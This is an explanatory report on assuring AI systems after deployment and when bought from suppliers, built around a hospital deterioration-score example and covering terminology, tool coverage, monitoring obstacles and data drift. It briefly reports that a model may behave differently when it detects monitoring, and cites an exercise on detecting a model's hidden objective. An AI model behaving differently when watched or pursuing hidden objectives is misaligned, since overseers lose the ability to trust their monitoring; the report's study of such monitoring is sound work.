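# AI assurance after deployment and for purchased AI services

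## What AI assurance checks, when, and for whom

AI assurance is the work of producing and assessing evidence that an AI system has the properties claimed for it. Those properties may be technical, such as how often its predictions are right, or concern fairness, security, legal compliance or fitness for a particular job. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. In *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the resulting data against an agreed benchmark, and communicating the result to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system.

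Suppose a hospital wants earlier warning when patients on its wards are getting worse. It buys a tool that calculates a risk score for every patient from the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic health record, and alerts a nurse when a score passes a threshold. The seller claims that the tool catches four out of five deteriorating patients some hours in advance. Assurance is the evidence behind that figure and any checking of it.

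Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, define assurance to include whether a system complies with the values of the organisation that uses it and whether it suits the specific use and setting. The four-in-five figure alone would not meet that definition. The seller can produce the figure in its own offices, but nobody can show that the tool suits this hospital without examining the hospital.

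### Assurance, audit, testing, certification and monitoring

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines most of these words for products and services of every kind. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. Running the hospital's tool over ten thousand old patient records and counting the deteriorations it catches would be a test. An audit gathers information about the thing and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. Going through the seller's files to see whether the seller followed its own rules for handling those records would be an audit. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the thing meets stated requirements, and a declaration is the same statement made by the provider about its own product. ISO and IEC have no word for such a statement by a buyer.

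The same vocabulary distinguishes verification from validation, which matters for purchased AI. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. For example, an assessor can verify a seller's claim that its tool caught four in five cases in a past trial, but can only validate the claim that it will do the same on a particular hospital's wards next year.

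Writers on AI use the word "audit" less consistently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. As they use the terms, an audit examines what a system produces, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines how people built the system, runs throughout, and is meant to help the builders improve. They acknowledge that other researchers say "audit" for much of what they call assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, proposes outside audits of the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. These audits would cover company practices as well as systems and continue through development and deployment.

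Other usages match neither of these. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines the two words into "assurance audit" and requires that the auditor have formal access and reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) appeals to ISO usage, which it interprets as auditing processes and evaluating products. But ISO/IEC list products and services among the things one can audit, so ISO usage gives that distinction little support.

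A hospital told that a tool "passed an audit" therefore does not know whether the auditor ran the model or only read the company's procedures. The confusion also has a commercial cost. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) blames differing terms across sectors and countries for fragmenting the field. Its survey of 1,347 UK business leaders found that 94% were familiar with performance testing and 61% with conformity assessment, but only 37% with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. It is probably least confusing to use "assurance" in the wide sense and treat audit, testing, certification and monitoring as ways of providing it. This is also close to official British usage, since the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession.

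Monitoring can mean anything from a dashboard to a field study. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. One alert on the ward could fail in several of these categories. The score might be correct but reach the nurse late because a server is down, or arrive on time and go unread. Assurance also requires somebody to compare the measurements with a claim and tell the people who rely on that claim.

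### Nine stages in the life of a system

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system's life into nine stages and uses them to sort more than 220 published tools for responsible AI. Few of the tools address the last two stages. The table applies the nine stages to the hospital's purchase.

| Stage | What happens | In the hospital example |
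|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | People ask what problem the system should solve and whether AI improves on the present arrangement | The hospital asks whether a score would add anything to the nurses' regular observations |
| Problem formulation | Designers turn the need into technical choices | The seller defines "deterioration", perhaps as a transfer to intensive care within twelve hours |
| Data collection | Developers select, sample and label data | The seller obtains past records from other hospitals |
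| Data processing | Developers clean and standardise the data | The seller converts units and decides what to do about missing blood pressures |
| Statistical modelling | Developers choose a type of model and fit it | The seller trains the model that computes the score |
| Testing | Developers check that the software runs correctly on varied inputs | The seller checks that a score still appears when a laboratory result is late |
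| Validation | Assessors ask whether accuracy, fairness and so on meet the threshold for use | The seller measures accuracy on records it held back; the hospital may repeat this on its own records |
| Deployment | The organisation fits the model into a larger decision process | The hospital connects the tool, sets the alert threshold and decides who responds |
| Monitoring | Somebody records how the model behaves over time and responds | Somebody counts missed deteriorations and ignored alerts |

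"Validation" here refers to a stage and has a looser meaning than the ISO and IEC term. The stages are also not strictly separate. Kuehnert and colleagues note that deployment and monitoring often overlap. For example, they would overlap if the hospital raised its alert threshold in the first month because nurses were getting too many false alarms.

The table has no row for purchase. A finished tool is bought somewhere between validation and deployment, so the organisation that carried out the first seven stages hands the system over to another just as it goes into use. DSIT allows for this by drawing development and deployment as two separate lines that cross. An organisation that builds its own system follows both lines, while one that buys a system follows only the deployment line and inherits the results of development.

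### Who does the checking

Four parties recur in any account of purchased AI. The supplier builds or sells the system; EU law calls it the provider and American texts usually say vendor. The deployer, here the hospital, puts the system to use in its own work. The assessor is whoever examines the evidence, and may belong to either organisation or to neither. The affected person is the patient, who in most cases will never see the score or the contract. (For Kuehnert and colleagues "deployer" is a job inside an organisation, a category that takes in testers and auditors. The organisational sense is the more useful one where a sale is involved.)

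Assurance also differs by who performs it. ISO/IEC call an activity first-party when the provider performs it, second-party when someone with a user's interest performs it, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The supplier's own accuracy study is first-party assurance. If the hospital runs the tool silently for a month and compares the scores with patient outcomes, that is second-party assurance. An independent laboratory that does the same comparison for publication provides third-party assurance. An outside consultant who works on behalf of the supplier and under its control still counts as first-party.

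Usage differs on that last rule. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls contractors hired by the developer, including the large accountancy firms, "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. A certification body that charges the supplier a fee would not count as third-party under this definition. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use "second-party" only for the contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying. They class the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before sale as third-party, though ISO and IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users. Kim and colleagues require only that the assessor come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company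 might qualify.

For purchased AI, the ISO and IEC scheme works best because it treats the buyer separately. The buyer has the most reason to check the system but often the least means of doing so. Being independent of the supplier does not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that a company's statements about its own system rest on full access but lack credibility, while outsiders are more credible but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Assurance firms have also told the UK government that lack of access to information about AI systems is a barrier to their work.

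"Third-party assurance" means that an outside party checks an AI system. Powell and Oswald use "third-party AI" for any system for which at least one stage of design, development or deployment takes place partly or wholly outside the organisation that will deploy it. A hospital has only the first if it asks a university to examine a model it built itself, and only the second if it buys a tool and relies on the seller's description. "Procured AI service" is a less confusing name for AI that the hospital buys, licenses or reaches over a network without building or fully controlling it.

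### Four ways to buy, and who can see what

What a buyer can check depends heavily on the form of the purchase. The arrangements below are typical, but contracts vary.

The simplest case is a finished product that the hospital installs on its own computers. Live patient data and any logs the product writes stay on site. The hospital also has a copy of the model, though often in a form it can run but not inspect. Only the supplier has seen the training data. After the sale, the supplier cannot observe the tool in use, and it learns that the tool missed a patient's deterioration only if the hospital reports it.

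A hospital can also acquire the same score without buying anything new. The maker of its electronic record system adds a deterioration feature in an update, and an administrator switches it on. The software already holds the patient data, the vendor keeps the model and decides what the logs contain, and the hospital sees only the reports the software provides. Because this requires no tender or new contract, it may happen without anyone asking for evidence. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on raised this problem. They said that vendors release updates rapidly and that it is hard to make sure new features in existing AI can be monitored before staff start using them.

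If the hospital uses the tool as a service over a network, it sends patient data to the supplier's servers and receives a score. The model stays with the supplier, who can replace it overnight without any action by the hospital. Both sides can log the requests and the scores. Usually only the hospital can connect a score with what later happened to the patient, but it cannot see what happens to the data it has sent. One workshop participant said of outside applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

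The chain is longest when the supplier builds its product on another firm's model, for instance by using a general-purpose language model to read the nurses' notes before computing the score. The supplier is then also a buyer. It can see the instructions it sends to the model and the replies, but it usually cannot see the model's training data, or its internal parameters unless the developer has published them. The developer may not know that these exchanges concern hospital patients. According to one source reviewed by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information back. According to another, personal data in activity logs and privacy promises to business customers can prevent such sharing.

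Evidence about each part of a chain like this does not simply add up to evidence about the whole. Powell and Oswald cite research warning that statistical guarantees for separate components may fail once the components are combined. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. That may be too strict for a narrow use, since the hospital could check the finished score directly against its own patients' outcomes, although the check would cover only the version it tested.

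One product can also combine these types. A feature inside the record system, for example, may be a network service that runs on a third company's model, and the hospital may not know this. In every case, a full check of the four-in-five claim needs both the supplier side's knowledge of how the model was developed and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patient.

### The problem: evidence from another time, setting and party

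Suppose the supplier established its figure in 2024, using records from three university hospitals, and a district hospital relies on it in 2026. The gap in time, the change of setting, or the supplier's own interests can each make the figure misleading for the district hospital. Patients and treatments change over the years (called drift), and the tool may change too. The district hospital may admit older patients and take blood tests less often. The supplier wanted to make a sale, and it chose what to measure and what to publish.

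Relying on other people's evidence can be reasonable. Few hospitals could repeat a supplier's whole study, and *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a fair case that shared independent assessments save each buyer the cost of doing its own, which particularly helps buyers with little expertise. But it is hard to know whether the evidence still applies. Tests before release are mostly done in controlled conditions, and Rao and colleagues point out that these cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input.

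Monitoring after deployment and assuring purchased systems are both forms of this problem. A hospital that built its own model ten years ago and hasn't checked it since knows where its evidence came from, but that evidence is out of date. If a hospital instead buys a tool tested last week on patients much like its own, the evidence is recent but the hospital must take it on trust. Hospitals often face both problems at once, and each makes the other harder. To monitor a purchased tool, the hospital needs to know which version is running and when it changed, which only the supplier can reliably tell it. To keep its accuracy figure correct, the supplier needs patient outcomes, which the hospital holds and may be unable to share.

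Powell and Oswald's interviewees therefore thought evidence should be reviewed repeatedly, on a set timetable and whenever someone detects or reports an error. The hospital could spend its first month with the tool comparing scores with outcomes on its own wards. It would then hold evidence from the right time and setting, but the supplier's next update could leave it without such evidence for the new version.

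## Which stages frameworks and tools cover, and why the later ones are thin

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which held 939 entries in July 2025. But such toolkits commonly leave out "continuous monitoring beyond deployment, or assurance of procured services", according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK. A hospital that wants to compare a purchased tool's scores with its own patients' outcomes needs both. The white paper grew out of an online workshop and gives no count to support its claim, so the claim is worth checking against reviews that did count.

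### Counts of tools by stage

Kuehnert and colleagues, whose nine stages the hospital example above follows, made the most detailed count. They searched two academic databases for combinations of terms such as "AI assurance" and "responsible AI framework" and took the top 100 papers for each combination, which gave 1,313 different papers. Five were reviews, so the team added the tools they listed. Discarding papers on other subjects, such as the use of AI in financial auditing, left 416 works. The team kept only those that gave a concrete method and made clear which stage or role it was for, leaving 226 tools. Two team members independently labelled a sample and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles.

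For 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%), the creators reported some check that the tool was usable or effective, even if only a hypothetical case study. The table shows which stages these 82 validated tools address. One tool can address several stages, and the numbers of tools are calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | Validated tools that address it | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
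| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

More than twice as many tools address modelling as address deployment or monitoring. The fewest address the first stage, the value proposition, when somebody should ask whether the system is worth having. Only three of the 82 tools address both the value proposition and monitoring. Two of those cover all nine stages: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, and a fairness checklist from Microsoft. The hospital would find much more help with training a model, which it will never do, than with deciding whether to buy one or checking it afterwards.

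The tools cover roles just as unevenly. Of the validated tools, 78.0% address the work of developers and 53.7% that of designers. Only 18.3% address an organisation's leaders, 11.0% its end-users and 9.8% the communities that a system affects. In the hospital, the last three groups are represented by the manager who signs the contract, the nurse who receives the alert and the patient.

These shares depend on how the team defined its categories. It coded each tool by the stage the tool is about, which may differ from the stage at which people use it. A model card, for instance, counts under statistical modelling, although nurses might consult it long after the modelling ended. The monitoring category is also broad enough to include a browser extension that shows users who might be targeting them with political advertisements, which would not help a ward count missed deteriorations.

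Other choices lower the monitoring figure. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools meant for a single type of model at a single stage, which would probably rule out a program that only checks one kind of model for drift. They also searched mainly published research, whereas Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in proprietary and open-source monitoring software. The 26.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the available help concerns monitoring, though it is better evidence of where researchers have put their effort.

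Two earlier reviews used different schemes. *Putting AI Ethics to Work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2022) collected 169 documents on AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 39 offered a practical tool. Many of the 39 applied to the use-case and design stages, and few to monitoring. Both reviews found few tools for monitoring, but they differ on the earliest stage. This may be because Ayling and Chapman classified tools by when people should use them, so an ethics questionnaire that a team fills in at the start would count as early whatever its questions are about.

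Ayling and Chapman also treated procurement as a separate stage, and their findings there give less support to the claim of neglect. About a third of the sixteen impact assessments they collected dealt with buying AI from outside vendors. In their table of results, procurement has fifteen marks and monitoring has seven (a tool can earn separate marks for data and for the model). But these assessments mostly help a buyer predict a system's effects before signing a contract. Only one of the sixteen included a baseline study, which measures conditions before the system arrives. Without one, a hospital has little to compare its later results with.

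*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sorts 390 tools for auditing AI by the steps of an audit, and also draws on interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. Roughly 190 of the tools help to set or manage standards, and roughly 120 measure performance, a group that includes monitoring software. Just over 40 help auditors to discover harms, 13 or 14 support campaigns for change afterwards, and two help to communicate results. An organisation that detects a fault after release will therefore find few tools to identify the people it has harmed or to get somebody to fix it.

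The interviewees were not satisfied even where tools were plentiful. An auditor at a technology start-up said of tools for monitoring and validation, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods". Others noticed that nobody was maintaining the tools they relied on.

The three reviews are not fully independent. Kuehnert and colleagues drew on the tools from both earlier reviews for their own, and all three teams worked mainly in English.

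Counting tools also gives a checklist that nobody opens the same weight as one that every hospital uses, and RAi UK found little evidence that organisations widely use any of the tools in the OECD's catalogue. A stage with few tools might also need only one good method. Even for the validated tools, there is seldom evidence that they work in real use. The creators of model cards, for example, validated them with two hypothetical case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook downstream harms. To learn whether better coverage of the late stages reduces harm, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes in hospitals that monitor their tools with outcomes in hospitals that don't. None of the three reviews attempted such a comparison.

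### Duties that frameworks name and methods they supply

Kuehnert and colleagues left out high-level guidance, so general frameworks need separate treatment. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

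Both documents address the period of use. In the NIST framework, Measure applies continuously and Manage includes incident response. Organisations should also return to Map, which deals with a system's context and risks, when these change. ISO/IEC 42001 follows a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The GAO framework contains questions and procedures for auditors, covering stages from the value proposition to monitoring.

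However, naming a duty is easier than supplying a method for meeting it. Even if the hospital accepts that it must monitor its tool's performance, it still has to decide how to find the deteriorations the tool missed, how many misses in a month are too many, and who may switch the tool off.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a proposal for continuous assurance in British government departments, compares coverage of four phases in the NIST framework, the OECD AI Principles, the EU AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook, which is guidance for central departments. It rates coverage of a phase as "dense" if the document specifies both an activity and some operational form for it, "partial" if it only names the activity, and "implicit" if a reader could infer the activity. One phase, activation, is the handover into live service, when staff record what normal operation looks like. Another,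 closed-loop learning, passes lessons from use back into design and purchasing, including at other organisations.

| Phase | NIST framework | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Live operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Closed-loop learning | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

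The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for some systems, and the Playbook recommends dashboards, drift detection, logs and periodic re-validation, so on this reading it is too strong to say that frameworks neglect monitoring. Their coverage of activation is weaker. If a ward gets thirty alerts a day in the tool's second year and nobody recorded how many it got in the first month, staff can't tell whether anything has changed.

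One person did the coding, and the same person is proposing a model whose main new features are the two thinly covered stages. A second coder might judge the coverage differently. A framework could also meet the generous standard of "some operational form" and still fall well short of a procedure that ward staff could follow.

Ojewale and colleagues make a similar complaint about the NIST framework. They credit it with covering safety, security, reliability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness, but find its guidance on specific evaluation techniques "fairly broad". Only 8% of the standards tools in their collection came with code or data, whereas most tools in every other category did. Some breadth is unavoidable in a document that must serve hospitals, banks and chatbot makers, and it can also be useful. One interviewee said that many organisations don't know where to begin,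 and that a tool with a framework such as NIST's built in helps them start.

Three years after the framework appeared, Rao and colleagues at NIST wrote that best practices and validated methods for monitoring were still "nascent".

Guidance on suppliers often takes the form of questions. Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, for US defence projects, has buyers ask whether they and the supplier have agreed who is responsible if a purchased system goes wrong in use, and whether both have budgeted for continuous monitoring. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* also includes procurement, use and the monitoring of risks in its scope. The hospital could usefully put the defence questions to its supplier, but the supplier could answer "yes, we have a budget" without telling the hospital which records to compare or promising to give notice when the model changes.

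### Why practitioners find monitoring hard

NIST released the report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, on 9 March 2026. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST described AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space" and invited comments on how it could help.

The team started with 23 papers and a set of categories drafted with some help from three language models. It held three workshops in April and May 2025. Of the first two, one had 33 people from federal agencies and one had 26 outside experts. The third had 157 people, including academics, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. The report puts the total number of outside experts at about 200. Meanwhile, the team expanded its literature to 87 papers by following up references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into the six monitoring categories described earlier, and into gaps,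 barriers and open questions. The team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

Each category has obstacles of its own:

- **Functionality.** To know whether a system still works as intended, an organisation needs ground truth, the correct answers or real outcomes against which to score it. These often arrive late, cost a lot or never appear.
- **Operations.** The parts of a system may run in different places and keep separate logs, which are hard to bring together.
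- **Human factors.** Users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply.
- **Security.** A model may behave differently when it detects that somebody is monitoring it.
- **Compliance.** Rules differ between countries and keep changing, and many organisations do not check whether users break their terms of service.
- **Large-scale effects.** A harm may spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single incident report would reveal it.

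Workshop participants focused more on human factors than the papers did, and less on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean human factors are underexplored.

Most of the explanations apply to more than one category. Participants said they lacked methods they could trust. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said, and another asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. This is partly because good monitoring depends on what the AI is used for. Counting patients whose deterioration was missed makes sense on a hospital ward but not in a bank, and one participant complained that such differences make it hard to build monitoring into shared platforms. Some organisations also have no plan for what to do when they find an anomaly.

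Poor visibility matters most for purchased systems, where the supplier and the deployer each hold information that the other lacks. But an employer can also be unaware of what its own staff do with AI, since they may use services through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise, reported by Shah and colleagues, in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on access to some of the training data, and the one team without access failed. Hospitals usually lack that access too. Still, finding a hidden objective is much harder than counting missed deteriorations, and patient outcomes are more useful than training data for that count.

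The pace of change makes organisations reluctant to invest in any one method. Manheim and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, think a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. RAi UK reports that a team in its own programme built a toolkit to help small firms meet transparency requirements, then lacked the capacity to update it as the rules and the technology changed. Firms that expect this may put off adopting a toolkit.

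One workshop participant said they have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless customers support it. Companies gain little by reporting incidents, and some have trade secrets to protect or could face legal liability. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, especially if a person has to review the outputs, and qualified people are hard to hire. Internal procedures can add delays, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies. According to discussion at RAi UK's workshop, small firms struggle to estimate what compliance is worth to them, so the cost of a toolkit looks disproportionate. Companies also feel less pressure when they never see a regulator act against a firm like theirs.

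All this is testimony from people with an interest in the subject. Nobody recorded the NIST workshops, so the report relies on notes. It groups the statements but doesn't measure how much each obstacle matters. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images, so some of the complaints will apply less well to a hospital's risk score.

Many of the reasons also apply to testing before release. Developers struggle to hire experts and keep up with new technology too, yet they have many tools for their stages. Visibility and incentives better explain why monitoring in particular is thinly covered. A researcher can build a fairness test with a public dataset and publish it within months. Developing a monitoring method requires a live system, outcomes that may take a year to arrive, and the cooperation of an organisation that the results could embarrass. This difference probably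 explains much of the imbalance in the counts. It also fits Kuehnert and colleagues' explanation that research on responsible AI favours technical tools for technical tasks.

The workshops left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. Participants also asked when an AI feature inside a commercial product is too small a change to need monitoring. The hospital whose record system gained a deterioration score in a routine update would have to decide for itself whether to monitor the score.

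### The case for checking early

Thin coverage of the late stages would matter less if early checks provided most of the benefit. Software engineers have long practised "shifting left", which means moving quality checks earlier in development. The supplier can change a specification if it notices during design that "transfer to intensive care" is a poor definition of deterioration. After release, it would have to retrain the model and persuade every customer to update, and some patients may already have been harmed. Participants in RAi UK's workshop said that evaluations can begin so late that the resulting changes become expensive, though they gave no figures.

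Kuehnert and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that many of the few tools for end-users and affected communities work only after deployment, when harm may already have begun. Someone who discovers that a developer trained a model on their private writing cannot get that privacy back. A model is also "impossible to retract", as a participant at the NIST workshops put it, once its developer has published its internal parameters for anyone to download.

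Early checks can also lead a team to drop a bad idea. RAi UK describes a project in which delivery managers at Kainos, a software company, used cards that raise questions about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. The cards led people to ask whether AI was the right tool for a particular use. Some managers worried about the extra time and clients' reactions, but the company concluded that the approach could produce better results overall. This is one firm's impression, and the project had no comparison group.

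The argument for early checks is sound, but it doesn't justify the present distribution of tools. If toolmakers had been guided by the fact that problems are easier to correct early, tools would cluster around the value proposition. Instead, they cluster around data and models, and the value proposition has the fewest tools of any stage in Kuehnert and colleagues' count.

For purchased AI, the supplier has finished the early stages before the hospital gets involved. The hospital does its own early check before it signs, when it can still ask whether it needs a score at all, demand better evidence or decline to buy. Afterwards it can change the alert threshold or switch the tool off, but it usually can't repair the model. Even a thorough check before signing can't find a fault that arises two years later because doctors have started treating patients differently.

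Checks before and after release also inform each other. Rao and colleagues want findings from use to shape the next round of pre-release testing, and the assurance framework of Kim and colleagues also covers a system's whole life. If the hospital reports cases of deterioration that its tool missed, the supplier can add them to the tests for the next version, and later buyers will benefit before the tool scores any of their patients.

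## Why results from before deployment stop holding

The supplier's four-in-five figure may be accurate for the records the supplier used and still be a poor guide to how the tool performs on the ward. The patients, the staff's habits and the tool itself can change independently, and each kind of change affects the figure differently.

### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Write x for what the tool receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood results, and y for what happens, with y = 1 if the patient deteriorates and y = 0 if not. P(x) is how common each combination of readings is, and P(y) is how common deterioration is. P(y|x) is the probability of deterioration for a patient with particular readings, which is what the tool tries to estimate. The three are connected, because averaging P(y|x) over all the patients who come in gives P(y):

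P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x), summed over all values of x.

Covariate drift is a change in P(x). Suppose the tool catches 90% of deteriorations in patients under 70 and 70% in older patients. If each group accounts for half of all deteriorations, the tool catches 80% overall. If a nursing home opens nearby and the older group's share rises to four-fifths, the tool catches only 74% overall, although it works as well as before for each group.

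A change in P(y) mainly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it does not. The table shows the expected results for a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients on each of two wards.

| | Ward where 10% deteriorate | Ward where 2% deteriorate |
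|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients who do not | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, if p is the share of patients who deteriorate:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

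The supplier's four-in-five figure is true on both wards, but nearly half of the alarms on the first ward are real, compared with about one in seven on the second.

Differences this large do occur. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, and the predicted probabilities were wrong until the researchers corrected for the difference. A buyer can therefore face this problem on the first day of use. The calculation in the table is also slightly optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. A ward with fewer deteriorations may have milder ones, which are harder to catch.

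When P(y|x) changes, the same readings correspond to a different probability of the outcome. Researchers usually call this concept drift, although some use the term for any loss of performance over time. If doctors adopt a better treatment for sepsis, a patient with a given blood pressure and temperature is less likely to deteriorate than the tool's training records imply.

Language models also become less accurate when the right answer to a question changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight large models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the current answer. The models often gave the outdated one because older literature dominated their training text. The questions can look the same as before, so a hospital that checks only a model's inputs could miss this kind of drift.

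### How models age on later data

Researchers measure how a model ages by fitting it to old records, freezing it and running it on records from later years. They usually check its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. For example, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

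*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts at triage whether a hospital will admit a patient, using 589,310 visits to an emergency department in Western Australia. The researchers fitted the model to visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. It still ranked patients well by their likelihood of admission, with a mean AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 on the original data. But when the researchers added up the probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the average error was 7.42 beds a day, compared with 0.04 on the original data.

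Part of that increase is expected, because a model nearly always gets the average right on the records used to fit it. Versions that the team retrained every three or six months are a fairer comparison. Their errors averaged between 4 and 4.5 beds, so a good deal of the error came from the model's age. The error was largest in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. Even with retraining, the error rose over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, which may have given recent changes too little weight.

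A model can also become worse at ranking cases by risk. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average daily error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds. With weekly retraining, the 2024 AUROC was 0.838 and the error was 1.78 beds.

A change of setting can reduce a model's accuracy more than the passage of several years. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a 2016 model that predicts severe tooth loss from answers to a US health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases had fallen from 101% of the predicted number to 79%. On a different US survey, the actual number was 135% of the predicted one. The model overpredicted cases in the 2024 data and underpredicted them in the other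 survey, so correcting for the change over time would have made the second error worse. The district hospital would therefore need more than newer records from the same university hospitals.

How developers train a model also affects how fast its performance decays. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), researchers trained clinical models at one health system and tested them at another. Performance fell by 1.77% over eight years with one training method and by 24.8% with another. However, the method with the slowest decay also had the lowest worst-case performance, an AUROC of 0.731.

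Image models show a similar trade-off. *Drift Happens* (2026) trains each model on data up to a series of cutoff dates, then averages its accuracy at each distance from the cutoff so that one unusually difficult period isn't mistaken for ageing. On old yearbook photographs, a small, simple network had a decay of 7.1%, compared with 9.1% for CLIP-B32, a larger model. Yet CLIP-B32 was more accurate on later photographs, at 64.1% against 62.3%. Rate of decay alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a product.

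Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a language model trained once, in January 2012, with one they updated every month. On later news articles, the older model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 30% higher. They also tested whether a developer could prepare a model for the future using only its past versions, by averaging them, shrinking the parameters of the latest one, or extending the trend from one version to the next. None of these methods consistently did better than using the latest version.

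Their models had at most 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, but greater capability does not seem to remove the problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* also describes experiments in which newer, more capable models often deteriorated faster on questions about the period after their release.

### Models that stayed stable, and retraining that did harm

A model's performance does not always decline over time. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it unchanged to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The score uses 14 questionnaire items, such as bullying and short sleep, to identify students who reported a suicide attempt in the past year. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860.

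Calibration changed but did not steadily worsen. The number of students reporting an attempt was 82.5% of the predicted number in 2017, 92.1% in 2019, 102.1% in 2021 and 90.2% in 2023. The error was largest after two years and smallest after six, so a rule that evidence expires after a fixed period would have worked poorly for this score.

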